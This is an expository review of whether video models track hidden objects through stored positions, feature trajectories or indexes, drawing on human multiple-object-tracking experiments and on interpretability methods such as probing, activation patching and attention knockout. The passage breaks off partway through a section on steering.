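# Whether video models track occluded objects by stored positions or by feature trajectories

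## What a model could keep of an object it cannot see

Tracking through occlusion means following an object while it is hidden behind or inside something else. When the object is inside a container, which may move and carry it along, the occlusion is called containment. Psychologists since Jean Piaget have studied how infants understand hidden objects. Computer-vision researchers took up the problem because cameras often lose sight of things, as when a pedestrian passes behind a truck or a person gets into a taxi that drives off. The problem now also arises for general video models, which are neural networks that answer questions about a clip or predict its missing parts. If such a model reliably answers questions correctly about a hidden object, it must use information it kept from earlier frames or can work out again from them. That information could be a code for the object's place, a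 chain of matched visual features, or a label that stays with the object.

The shell game is the usual small example. A hand lowers the leftmost of three identical cups over a ball on a table, and then the left and middle cups change places. The ball is now in the middle, but no single frame shows this, because the early frames show the ball on the left and the last frame shows only the three cups. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) uses computer-rendered clips of this kind, which a viewer can solve only by following the cups' motion.

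### Existence, place and identity

Discussions of hidden objects often treat three abilities as one. Object permanence is representing that a hidden object still exists, whether or not the model also represents where it is or which object it is. Location is representing where the object is now. Identity is linking the object to a particular one seen earlier. In the shell game, permanence is representing that "there is still a ball under one of these cups", location that "it is under the middle cup", and identity that "the middle cup is the one that came down over the ball".

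If nobody moves the cups after the ball disappears, the right answer is the place where the ball was last in view. Liu and Lee count such zero-swap clips as tests of permanence only. But passing them doesn't establish even that, because a model could report where the ball was in the opening frames without representing the ball as still there.

The psychologists Meltzoff and Moore (1998), in *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, distinguish having the same features from being the same individual object, which they call numerical identity. Two cans of Coke have the same features, but only one is yours, and to tell which one, you have to trace where it has been. The game is hard because the three cups have the same features but are numerically distinct.

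Meltzoff and Moore also distinguish object permanence from extrapolation. Infants of four to five months who watch an object slide behind a screen look to the far edge before the object comes out. An infant or a video model could predict where the object will reappear by extending its visible path forward in time, without representing the object while it is hidden. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that the model represented the hidden object.

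A hidden object's location has to be tracked differently when its container moves. *Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian, Kleinfeld et al., 2020) sorts video frames by whether the target is visible, occluded, contained in something at rest, or carried by a moving container. A system can estimate where a pedestrian behind a bus is from the pedestrian's earlier motion. A carried object moves with its container, so its earlier motion doesn't help and the system has to follow the visible container instead. For a ball under a cup, the last place the ball was seen is correct while the cup is at rest but usually becomes wrong once the cup moves.

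### Frames, tokens and attention

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that process their input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) describes the usual steps for video. The system samples some frames and cuts each one into small square patches, and a vision encoder turns the patches into tokens. One model in the study takes 8 frames at 144 tokens each, or 1,152 tokens per clip. Some other models merge two consecutive frames into one set of tokens.

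The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token. The main operation in a layer is attention, by which one token fetches information from others. Each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and gives the token the weighted sum of the values:

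softmax(q·kᵀ / √d + M) · v

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is their length, and M is a mask that can block chosen links by setting their scores to minus infinity. Attention within a frame can combine the patches of a cup into a representation of the whole cup. Attention across frames lets a token in frame 5 read from frame 4, and it is the main way a plain transformer carries information from earlier frames to later ones. Because each layer works on the output of the layer below, a calculation whose steps each depend on the previous one can use up layers quickly.

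A vision-language model (VLM) feeds these visual tokens to a language model, which answers in text. The question's tokens usually come after the video's, and the mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In that order, the question's tokens can attend to every frame, but the video's tokens cannot attend to the question, so the model does its computation in the video tokens before anything in its input has singled out the ball.

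A video predictor learns to fill in the missing parts of a video or continue it. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies V-JEPA 2, a predictor from Meta. Its encoder turns the visible regions of a clip into feature vectors, and a separate network infers the feature vectors of the missing regions. Other predictors restore missing pixels or produce the next token of a compressed video. None of these models is asked a question, so a researcher has to work out what the prediction implies about the hidden object, for instance by comparing it with the features of a clip that contains the object and of one that does not.

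### Stored position

On the stored-position account, the model holds an internal code for the hidden object's position. The code is frozen if it keeps the last position seen, and updated if it changes as the object moves. After the swap in the example, a frozen code still represents "left", which is wrong, while an updated code represents "middle". Both codes represent the same position for an object at rest behind a screen, so distinguishing them requires an object that moves while hidden.

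Xie and Alanwar designed a test of video predictors that distinguishes an updated position from a frozen one. They render a ball, hide its path, and compare the model's prediction for the hidden region with three possible worlds. In the moving world the ball has continued at the same speed, in the static world it has stopped where it was last visible, and in the empty world it is gone. A prediction closest to the moving world is what an updated position would produce. One closest to the static world fits a frozen position, and one closest to the empty world means the object has dropped out of the prediction.

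Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, isolated one form that a place code can take. They showed VLMs still images with an object in each cell of a four-by-four grid and a question naming the object, then recorded the models' activations at the object's word. From the activation for each cell they subtracted the average over all sixteen cells, which removes most of the word's meaning and leaves what depends on place. They then averaged the remainder over many objects to get one vector per cell, which they call a spatial ID. They propose that the word's token attends to the patch showing the object and copies that patch's positional code. Because the objects were visible, spatial IDs show a format that a stored position could have, but not that a model keeps one through occlusion.

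A frozen code only has to be stored, but updating a code takes a rule that combines the object's last place with what has just happened ("it was on the left, left and middle changed places, so it is in the middle"), and the model has to apply that rule at every swap. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, changed a VLM so that it could do this. When each attention layer in their version processes a new group of frames, it reads its own output for the earlier groups, so the result of the last swap is available when the next one arrives.

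### Feature trajectory

Under the feature-trajectory account, the model links an object's visual features from one frame to the next, without a separate code for the object's position. These matches form a path that the model can follow forward or rebuild when producing an answer.

Attention is well suited to this kind of matching because comparing queries with keys is a search for similar content. In *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, Nam, Son and colleagues (2025) extracted such paths from models that generate video by removing noise in many small steps. They compared the query of a point in the first frame with the keys of all positions in a later frame and kept the position with the highest score. They repeated this for every later frame and joined the positions into a track. Comparing queries with keys produced better tracks than comparing the features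 that the layers pass on, and a few layers did most of the matching. This method links each frame to the first one rather than to its neighbour, but the principle is the same.

Nam and colleagues scored their tracks only on visible points. Feature matching has trouble explaining how a model tracks a hidden ball, because the ball has no features to match. If the left cup comes down over the ball, the model can link the ball's features to the cup at that moment and match the cup from then on. Behind a stationary screen, the model has no such object to follow, so the chain of matches breaks and the model needs another way to keep track of the ball.

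Identical cups cause a second difficulty. When a cup moves, its features match all three cups in the next frame about equally well. Only nearness can distinguish them, so the model has to match patches by position as well as appearance, and the frames have to be close enough in time for the nearest cup to be the right one. A feature trajectory through a shell game therefore uses position at every link between frames, even though the model need not store a position for the ball at any time.

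### Index

The index account comes from the psychology of visual attention. Leslie, Xu and colleagues (1998), in *Indexing and the object concept*, describe an index as a mental token that points at an object without representing any of its properties. They compare it to a finger, which can point at a thing without conveying its colour or shape. In their theory, the mind uses location to assign an index, but assigns it to the object there, not to the location, so the index follows the object as it moves. Only a few indexes are available at once, probably no more than four. Colour and shape can be attached to an index later, but the index does not depend on them, so it can stay with a thing that changes its appearance completely, as a seedling does when it grows into a tree. For a hidden object, the index gives access to an approximate place such as "somewhere behind the screen".

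For a model, the account means that an internal label stays with one object while the object's place and look change. The label carries no information about the object, but the model uses it to look up the object's place. After the swap, the label for the cup hiding the ball would be the same, but the lookup result would change from "left" to "middle".

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, use an explicit label kept outside the VLM. A separate tracking program draws a number on each cup and follows the cups through the shuffle. The VLM answers only one question, which numbered cup the ball is under just after it disappears. At the end, the system lists the cups' numbers from left to right to find the ball's position. Yang and colleagues call the VLM's step binding and the rest maintenance. The number contains nothing about place or colour, as the index account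 requires, but the tracking program still needs the visible video to keep it on the right cup. The index account specifies what the model keeps but not how the label stays attached, which could be by matching features or by following places.

A model can also use an object's position as its label. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that a VLM describing one of several objects in a still image first represents the object's position, then uses that position in later layers to retrieve its colour and shape. They call these labels position IDs. In a still image, a position ID behaves like an index because each object stays in one place. Once objects move, it no longer does, because a label based on an object's old position would retrieve whichever object is there now.

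### Re-identification

A model can also answer correctly without any of this, by re-identification, which means recognising an object by its appearance when it returns, without having followed it. If a red ball rolls behind a screen and a red ball comes out, the model can match the frames before and after. This also works in the shell game whenever the cups look different. If the ball goes under the only blue cup, the model can find the blue cup in the last frame and ignore every frame in between. Liu and Lee found such cups in the filmed cup games of the Perception Test, a benchmark, along with transparent cups that show the ball.

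A model that matches objects by appearance will usually give the same answers on ordinary video as one that uses an updated position, an unbroken feature chain or an index. Matching by appearance fails when objects are exact copies of each other, but most objects in ordinary video are not. A high score on ordinary video is therefore weak evidence that a model uses any of the other three methods.

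### Combinations, and when the work happens

One system can use all of these accounts. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) represents each object by a vector called a slot, with 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for position. When the visual evidence for an object drops, the system stops updating the appearance numbers but keeps updating the position. A component called the walker matches features from frame to frame, starting from whatever now occupies the place where the object was last in view, and shifts the stored position by the distance that content travels. When something that fits the stored appearance turns up, the system assigns it to the old slot. *iSEE* therefore combines a stored position, feature matching to update it, and re-identification when the object reappears. The slot also works much like an index, although it holds content.

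Two useful questions about a model are what it keeps while an object is out of sight and whether it works out the object's location during the video or only when asked. Suppose a ball is hidden under a cup and the cups change places five times. A model that works out the location during the video has the ball's position, or a label on the cup hiding it, after each swap. A model that works it out only when asked could keep just the starting position and the information about each swap, then combine them.

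*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies the question of timing in text. It uses stories about objects in boxes to test whether a language model updates the contents of all the boxes as it reads, or represents only whether an object is in the box that the question names. When the question comes last, a model that updates as it reads has to track everything it might be asked about, while a model that waits for the question can limit itself to one box.

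A model also need not apply the swaps one at a time. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes language models that learned to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. One of the two methods they learned involves an associative scan, which merges neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones and then merges those, so the network can reach the final arrangement without updating the objects' positions after each swap. The unmodified VLM that Ye and colleagues trained for comparison is an intermediate case. It works out the ball's position while the video runs, but the result appears one layer higher about every two swaps, and the model runs out of layers after roughly ten.

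To keep an updated position, a model has to do work during the video. A frozen position doesn't require this, and the model could still reach the right answer from it if it also kept the swaps. Feature matching can happen either during the video or after the question, since most VLMs still have the tokens of all the frames when the question arrives. With an index, the model keeps the label attached to its cup during the video and looks up the cup's position when the question arrives. For a video predictor, the equivalent of the question is the point when it has to fill in the region where the object would be.

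## Experiments on people: by place or by index

The distinction between stored positions and indexes comes from research on human attention. By the 1980s most researchers agreed that people attend to one region of the visual field at a time and can move that region quickly without moving their eyes. With this ability alone, people would have to follow several moving objects by attending to each in turn and remembering where it was when they last attended to it. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that vision also has a small number of indexes, which are pointers that stay attached to objects as they move. *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988) introduced a task to test this proposal.

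### Multiple object tracking

Seven students watched a screen with ten identical plus signs. Between one and five of them flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students kept their eyes on a central square and pressed a key if a target briefly turned into a solid square, but not if another sign did. With five targets, they still responded correctly to 85.6% of the target changes.

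Psychologists call this task multiple object tracking, and most of the experiments below are versions of it. The targets look the same as the other objects, so only their history distinguishes them.

Pylyshyn and Storm saw that a viewer could also solve the task by storing the position of every target in a list. The viewer attends to the first stored position, takes the nearest object to be the target, records that object's new position, and moves on to the next entry. This procedure fails when a target moves so far between two visits that another object is nearer to the target's stored position. How often this happens depends on the speed of the objects, the distances between them and the speed of attention, so one can calculate how well a person using the procedure would do.

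For their second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm made a display on which the procedure should do badly. Four targets moved among four other objects at about 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length), changing course several times a second, and each target always had another object within 1.5 degrees. The experimenters then applied the procedure to the animations. Even if attention moved at 250 degrees per second, the fastest estimate they knew of, the procedure would have kept track of the flashing target on fewer than 8% of trials. Using each target's velocity to predict its next position raised this only to under 20%. A more generous simulation, in which attention moved more slowly but could recover a lost target by luck, reached 39.8%. The eleven participants scored 87.1%. They could not have been following three targets and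 guessing about the fourth, because that would have given 78.6%.

These figures are evidence against a table of positions that a single focus of attention updates one entry at a time. They aren't evidence against stored positions in general, because the calculation doesn't apply to a system that updates all four entries at once. While every object stays in view, a table updated all at once and a set of indexes predict the same scores.

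### Visual indexes and object files

Pylyshyn's proposal became known as visual index theory. He called the pointers, or indexes, FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation". An index holds no information about its object, so the viewer has to follow it to the object to check whether the object has just flashed. The indexes would follow the targets in parallel, but the viewer would check objects one at a time. This would explain why people in the 1988 experiments responded more slowly when they had more targets, which would otherwise seem to conflict with the theory. Pylyshyn and Storm left open a simpler explanation, that a single parallel process has limited resources, which are stretched further with every added target.

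Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs (1992) proposed a fuller record, a temporary "object file" that opens when a person attends to an object. The file holds the object's colour, shape and current location, and is updated as these change. Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999), in *Tracking Multiple Items Through Occlusion*, list the three operations that manage the files. Correspondence determines whether an object in view is new or has moved there from a location recorded in an existing file. Reviewing retrieves the object's earlier features, including ones no longer visible. Impletion combines the old and new information into what the person sees, such as one object moving rather than two objects appearing in succession.

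The two theories overlap. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) describe the object file as a position marker that sticks to the object, with colour and shape bound to the marker. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that an index might be the first phase of a file, before it has any features. In the terms used here, an object file is an index with a stored position and some appearance attached. When an object goes out of sight and something comes back, both theories need a rule for deciding which index or file the returning thing belongs to.

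### Going out of sight, or out of existence

Scholl and Pylyshyn tested whether people can track objects through occlusion. Fifteen students followed four of eight identical white squares for ten seconds, then one square flashed and they reported whether it was a target. In the occlusion condition, the squares passed behind two horizontal bars, and each one disappeared completely two or three times per trial, for about a third of a second on average. The other three conditions used the same paths. In one, the squares stayed in full view as they crossed the bars. In another, the bars were invisible, and each square instantly vanished on reaching a bar and instantly reappeared on the other side. In the third, each square shrank to nothing around its own centre and later grew back from a point, with the same area visible at every moment as in the occlusion condition.

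Accuracy was about 90% when the squares stayed in view and not significantly different when they passed behind the bars, but it was significantly lower when they blinked out or shrank. In follow-up experiments, making the bars invisible did not impair tracking as long as the squares disappeared progressively along a fixed edge, as they would behind a real object. Giving each square its own set of invisible bars did not impair tracking either, although no real scene could look like that. Tracking got worse when the squares disappeared from the wrong side, with the trailing edge stopping and the leading edge drawing back towards it, away from the bar.

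Scholl and Pylyshyn conclude that the visual system keeps an index or file open when the way an object disappears suggests that something is in front of it. In the first two experiments, though, the difference in tracking performance between occlusion and full view was nearly significant, so a small effect of occlusion could have gone undetected with a sample of fifteen. The design also leaves open how the index finds its object again, because a square travelled only about one degree while out of sight and other squares were rarely close enough to cause confusion. Either its last visible position or the position predicted from its motion would have been enough to identify the right square.

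Later work complicates the idea that occlusion is special. In *How do we track invisible objects?* (2006), Todd Horowitz and colleagues found that people tracked better when all the objects vanished together than when they vanished one by one, and that adding the gradual edge cues of occlusion made tracking worse. People may well have another way to bridge the gap when the whole display goes blank, such as remembering a single snapshot of all the positions.

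### Where a returning object has to be

An experimenter can test whether people remember an object's last position or extrapolate its path by making the object vanish while it is moving and varying where it reappears. If people remember the last position, they should recover the object best there, and their accuracy should fall with distance from it in any direction. If they extrapolate, they should recover the object best where its path would have taken it by the time it reappears. Xie and Alanwar ask much the same question about video predictors, using moving and static worlds.

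Keane and Pylyshyn ran five experiments of this kind for *Is motion extrapolation employed in multiple object tracking?* (2006). In one, as described in *A simple proximity heuristic allows tracking of multiple objects through occlusion* (Franconeri, Pylyshyn and Scholl, 2012), the objects vanished for 450 milliseconds and then reappeared where they had vanished, 3.1 degrees ahead on their paths, or 3.1 degrees to the side.

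| Where the object returned | Distance from last place seen | Distance from extrapolated place | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it vanished | 0° | 3.1° | Highest |
| Ahead on its path | 3.1° | 0° | Lower |
| To the side | 3.1° | 4.4° | As low as ahead |

The order is what we would expect if people stored the position where each object disappeared. They did not track objects better when the objects reappeared exactly where their motion would have put them. Keane and Pylyshyn also found that varying the gap from 150 to 900 milliseconds made almost no difference, while accuracy fell steadily as objects jumped farther. The result held when the objects disappeared gradually, as if behind something, and even when they reappeared at the predictable place in three out of four trials.

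Franconeri and colleagues suspected that these displays were biased against extrapolation. Many objects disappeared at once, which is rare outside the laboratory, and there were no visible occluders to show where an object might reappear. In their own experiments, circles went behind visible bars one at a time. People tracked four of eight circles for eight seconds, then clicked on the four they thought were targets. Random clicking would get half of them right on average.

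The first experiment varied where circles came out along the far edge of the bar. Accuracy was 84.5% when a circle came out two diameters above or below its point of entry, and 75.8% at four diameters. It made no significant difference whether the shift matched the circle's upward or downward motion. In a second experiment, a circle came out either on its straight path, where a viewer should expect it, or level with its point of entry, which was nearer but usually wrong. Accuracy was 92.7% for the nearer exit and 89.9% for the expected one, where it fell as the path got steeper. Accuracy was about the same when a circle turned by 60 degrees behind the bar (86%) as when it turned by 30 (87%).

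In the last experiment, a circle that went behind the bar could reappear from an invisible slit in the bar's centre, from the far edge as normal, or from empty space beyond it. People tracked 93.5%, 87.8% and 81.3% of the targets respectively, so they did best when the circle emerged from the slit, even though that exit was physically impossible. The ranking was the same when every exit was the same distance from the centre of gaze. Franconeri and colleagues conclude that the visual system matches a returning object to the nearest remembered position, and ignores both the object's heading and the shape of whatever hid it.

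These displays are a limited test of extrapolation because the circles reappeared the moment they had fully disappeared, although crossing the wide bar in the second experiment should have taken about 0.7 seconds. This timing kept distance from being confounded with time. But a stored position that kept moving at the circle's old speed would also have been near the point of entry at that moment, so it too would favour a near exit. The experiments do count against the idea that people work out the exit in advance and wait for the object there. The evidence against an updated position comes more from Keane and Pylyshyn's gaps, which gave the stored position time to move.

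### One target, two targets, four targets

Nearly all of these results come from people following four targets. Fencsik, Klieger and Horowitz (2007) thought that people who prefer the last place seen might still be able to use motion. They made objects jump forward during a blank, after showing people either two seconds of the objects' motion or only a still picture of where the motion ended. The jump was the same in both cases, so any advantage for the moving display had to come from knowing how the objects had been moving. People had this advantage when tracking two targets but not when tracking four. Iordanescu, Grabowecky and Suzuki (2009) asked people tracking three targets to click where a given target had been when it disappeared. The clicks tended to land ahead of that point, in the direction of travel.

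The evidence that people follow a hidden path is clearer with a single target. In *Tracking an occluded visual target with sequences of saccades*, people's eyes stayed reasonably close to the true path of one hidden object for up to three seconds, mostly by making small jumps. Eyes guided only by the object's last visible position would have stayed where it disappeared. *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking*, a review, describes the opposite pattern with four visible targets. Lukavský and Děchtěrenko showed people the same movements forwards and backwards and compared where they looked. The direction of the offset between the two recordings showed that the eyes trailed the targets, by 114 milliseconds on average.

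A lag of this kind might explain why, in Keane and Pylyshyn's results, objects were much easier to recover when they returned at a point they had already passed than when they returned ahead. If the two distances are equal, a stored position that exactly matches where the object disappeared would not explain the difference, but one that is slightly out of date would, because it lies closer to the point behind. Gaze and memory need not lag by the same amount, so this is only a possibility.

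Two other findings suggest that people do more than store positions. According to Franconeri and colleagues, *Attentional resources in visual tracking through occlusion* (Flombaum, Scholl and Pylyshyn, 2008) found that people tracking objects detected small dots better when the dots fell on hidden objects than on visible ones. People evidently attend to hidden targets, though holding a fixed position in memory might need as much attention as updating one. *Tracking objects that move where they are headed* used triangles instead of circles. After a brief blank, people recovered the targets better if the triangles had pointed the way they were moving, which nearness alone cannot explain. So matching by nearest remembered position describes people tracking four identical targets fairly well, but people also use direction when there are fewer targets or when the objects show their heading.

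### Which target is which

These results don't show whether people have indexes, because an index could find its object after a gap by checking where the object was last seen. The reappearance experiments test how an index reattaches to its object, and their results would be the same if people had no indexes and only remembered four places.

A better test is to ask people which target is which. If every target has its own index, someone told at the start which target is number three should be able to identify it at the end. *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* reports that people are poor at this even for targets they have tracked successfully. Pylyshyn, who wrote the paper, found this puzzling because he had argued that tracking an object logically requires keeping track of it as an individual.

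The ordinary task cannot reveal when two targets pass close together and swap labels, because the viewer still knows that both are targets and answers every question correctly. Defenders of indexes can therefore say that the labels exist but sometimes swap, or that people cannot easily attach a name to a label. Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, take the results as evidence that people may not need labels. They add two experiments and a computational model of the task. If people remembered four unnamed places and moved each one to the nearest object, they would be good at saying whether an object is a target and poor at saying which target it is.

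## What probing and attribution can show, and a test that separates the accounts

Psychologists have to infer what a viewer remembers about a hidden object from the viewer's answers. With a neural network, researchers can also record the activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and change some of them before the rest of the network runs. Recording shows what information is present at a point in the network, and changing the activations shows whether the output depends on that information.

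### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from one activation vector. To look for a hidden ball, a researcher runs a trained model on many shell-game clips, leaves its weights alone, and records the vector h at one token in one layer. Each vector gets a label, which is the slot where the ball is at that moment. The researcher then fits a matrix A and a vector b on some of the clips so that

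p(slot) = softmax(Ah + b)

favours the right slot as often as possible, and measures accuracy on the remaining clips. Doing this for every layer shows where in the network the slot becomes readable.

High accuracy on new clips means h contains the ball's slot in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Accuracy at chance means only that a weighted sum can't extract it from that token in that layer. The slot could still be in another token, spread over several tokens, or stored in a way that only a more flexible probe could read.

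Flexible probes can learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this contributes to a probe's score. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

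*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for rewarding pure memorising and not resembling language, since "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others but always has one tag in the control task. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task. By selectivity, it was the worst of the methods compared, although another of the paper's tests gave the opposite ranking. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning about a probe, but a poor way to rank probes of different kinds.

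In a shell game, a probe could memorise the history of the clip. Three starting slots and three possible swaps give only nine different one-swap games and 27 two-swap games. If h contains the starting slot and a record of the swaps, a flexible probe could work out the ball's slot even though the model never did. A suitable control would assign each history a random slot and keep it the same across backgrounds and camera angles. Testing on longer games than the probe was fitted on also makes memorising useless. Ye and colleagues did this by fitting probes on the first 30 swaps of a game and testing them on all 100.

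### When the token's own position gives the answer away

Position is an awkward property to probe for, because a vision transformer needs to represent where each patch is to tell one arrangement of patches from another. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a patch's place in a grid of 196. In one model the probe was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) reports that a linear probe could recover a token's position in nearly all the vision transformers tested.

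Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the ball's slot, always using activations from the token of the cup that hides the ball. The correct label is then the token's own location, so the probe can score almost perfectly even if the model doesn't track the ball. The simplest remedy is to read from the same token in every clip, such as the marker that closes a group of frames, because its position doesn't depend on where the ball is.

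Another remedy is to remove the positional part of the activations before probing. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits activations into a positional part and a content part, then trains a probe to predict each patch's coordinates from the content part alone. The probe performs at chance if the split worked. In clips of a hidden ball, subtracting each token's average over many clips removes what is constant at that token and leaves what varies between clips, including any code for the ball. Deleting every direction that carries position would be riskier, because a model could encode the ball's position in the same directions as patch positions, and the deletion would then remove both.

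*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar confound in text. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will rescue an answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so they detected something besides position. A shell-game study could do the same by shuffling the labels for the ball's slot among clips with the same number of swaps.

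### Information that the model does not use

Even a perfectly controlled probe cannot show whether the information it decodes affects the model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a small vision transformer trained to count shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a single shape's token more than 90% of the time, but replacing that token's activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet replacing that token's activations could change the answer from one to two.

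Larger models behave similarly. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could read the visual evidence for the right answer from intermediate layers of three VLMs, but only interventions in the late layers shifted the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an even greater mismatch in one model, where a probe reached an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5.

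### Activation patching

Activation patching tests use directly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher picks two inputs that differ in one respect, such as two clips in which the ball goes under different cups. The model processes the first clip, the donor, and the researcher saves its activations. The model then processes the second clip, the recipient, and at a chosen layer l and token i the researcher overwrites the activation:

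h_recipient(l, i) ← h_donor(l, i)

The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher checks whether the answer has moved towards the donor's. Repeating this over layers and tokens shows where the difference between the clips affects the answer.

The usual measure compares log-probabilities. Let LD be the log-probability of the donor's answer minus that of the recipient's answer. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* defines it, the normalised logit difference is

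NLD = (LD_patched − LD_recipient) / (LD_donor − LD_recipient)

It is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when the patch makes the model answer fully as it did for the donor.

A positive result shows that the copied activations carry a difference between the two clips and that the model uses it. The result applies only to the difference the researcher built in. If the clips differ in where the ball is hidden, they can show where the model handles the ball's location, but not where it represents that there are three cups, since both clips have three.

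The direction of the copy also matters. Copying activations from a clip the model gets right into an altered clip tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the altered clip into the good one tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two tests can disagree. Restoring one component does nothing if the answer needs two together, and damaging one does nothing if either is enough. For example, if a model stored the ball's slot at both the cup's token and the end-of-frame marker, overwriting only one copy would wrongly suggest that it doesn't matter. Some networks also have backup components that become active when another fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these compensated for about 70% of the loss.

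A patch can also have no effect because it is applied too late. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired images with copies that lacked some cue, such as a misleading background. At each layer of an image classifier, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. This removed most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but little in later ones, because the cue's influence had already spread to other parts of the network. Wang and Lu conclude from such a null result only that patching the original location is no longer enough to remove the cue's influence. For a hidden ball, a null result from patching the cup's tokens could mean that tokens for later frames had already taken in information from them, so researchers need to try other layers and wider groups of tokens before drawing a conclusion.

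A patch in a very late layer has the opposite problem. It may change the answer because it carries the donor's finished answer, which would happen however the model had found it.

The pattern across layers can also show how a model arrives at a state. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* predicts the pattern each algorithm would produce. If a model applies one swap per layer, a probe at layer l should recover the right arrangement for the first l steps of a sequence. If the model merges neighbouring swaps into larger ones, the number of steps the probe gets right should double with each layer. Patching results should also differ, because the part of the sequence that still affects the answer shrinks at a different rate under each algorithm.

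Patching needs a separate run for every layer and token. Attribution patching approximates all of these at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output measure M:

effect ≈ (h_donor − h_recipient) · ∇M

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with actual patching in two models that control robots. Attribution patching closely matched the true effects in one model but not in the other. Researchers can therefore use it to find candidates, but they have to confirm those candidates by actual patching.

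### Attention knockout

Attention knockout cuts a link between tokens instead of changing their contents. Kim and colleagues did this with the mask M in the attention formula, then measured the relative change in the probability p of the model's original answer:

change = 100 × (p_knockout − p_base) / p_base

They used only clips the model had answered correctly, since blocking a link in a model that is guessing reveals nothing. When they blocked attention in too few layers, information got past the block through the residual connections, which carry each token's vector forward from layer to layer, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time.

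*An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) blocks a video model's attention from the question to the video, between frames, or within a frame. A large drop in performance shows that the answer relied on that attention in the layers where it was blocked. If the drop is small, the model may still have received the same information earlier or by another route.

For hidden objects, the most informative attention links to cut are those between the question and the earlier frames. If the question's tokens can attend only to the last frame and the marker closing it, a model that had already computed the ball's position could still read it there, but a model that goes back through the video after the question could not.

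Attention weights can't replace an intervention, because a large weight isn't evidence of a large effect. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that one part of an attention head determines where it reads and another determines what it passes on. A head can therefore put most of its weight on the right cup and pass on nothing about the ball. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) selected heads in several VLMs whose attention was spread widely over the frames, then amplified their output. In one model, amplifying such heads in layers 20 to 25 raised accuracy on questions about time by 2.4 percentage points. Amplifying heads chosen the same way elsewhere in that model changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and in another model it sometimes lowered accuracy by a full point.

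### Replacing tokens with a neutral embedding

*CircuitProbe* also tests which parts of a video matter by replacing their tokens before they reach the language model. The replacement is the average of all visual tokens from 10,000 ordinary photographs, which keeps the vectors at a realistic size but removes what they show. On clips selected because one model had answered them correctly, replacing the tokens that covered the object in question (354 on average) cut that model's accuracy on open-ended questions from 100% to 17.3%. Because removing any large part of the input could harm a model, the control replaced 900 random tokens, which cut accuracy only to 89.3%.

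A large drop in accuracy shows that the model needs the information in those tokens, but a small drop may mean that neighbouring tokens contain it too, since the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. Replacing the tokens around the object as well lowered accuracy further, to 7.4% with a border two tokens wide.

Blanking frames can show which frames a model needs to track a hidden ball, but not when it uses them. Blanking the frame in which the cup comes down over the ball would make the game unsolvable under every account. Blanking a swap would also make the model fail, whether it updates a stored position or follows the cup's features.

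### Steering with an averaged direction

Patching copies everything that an activation contains. Steering tries to change one property. A researcher records activations for many clips with the ball in slot 1 and many with the ball in slot 2, averages each group, and subtracts:

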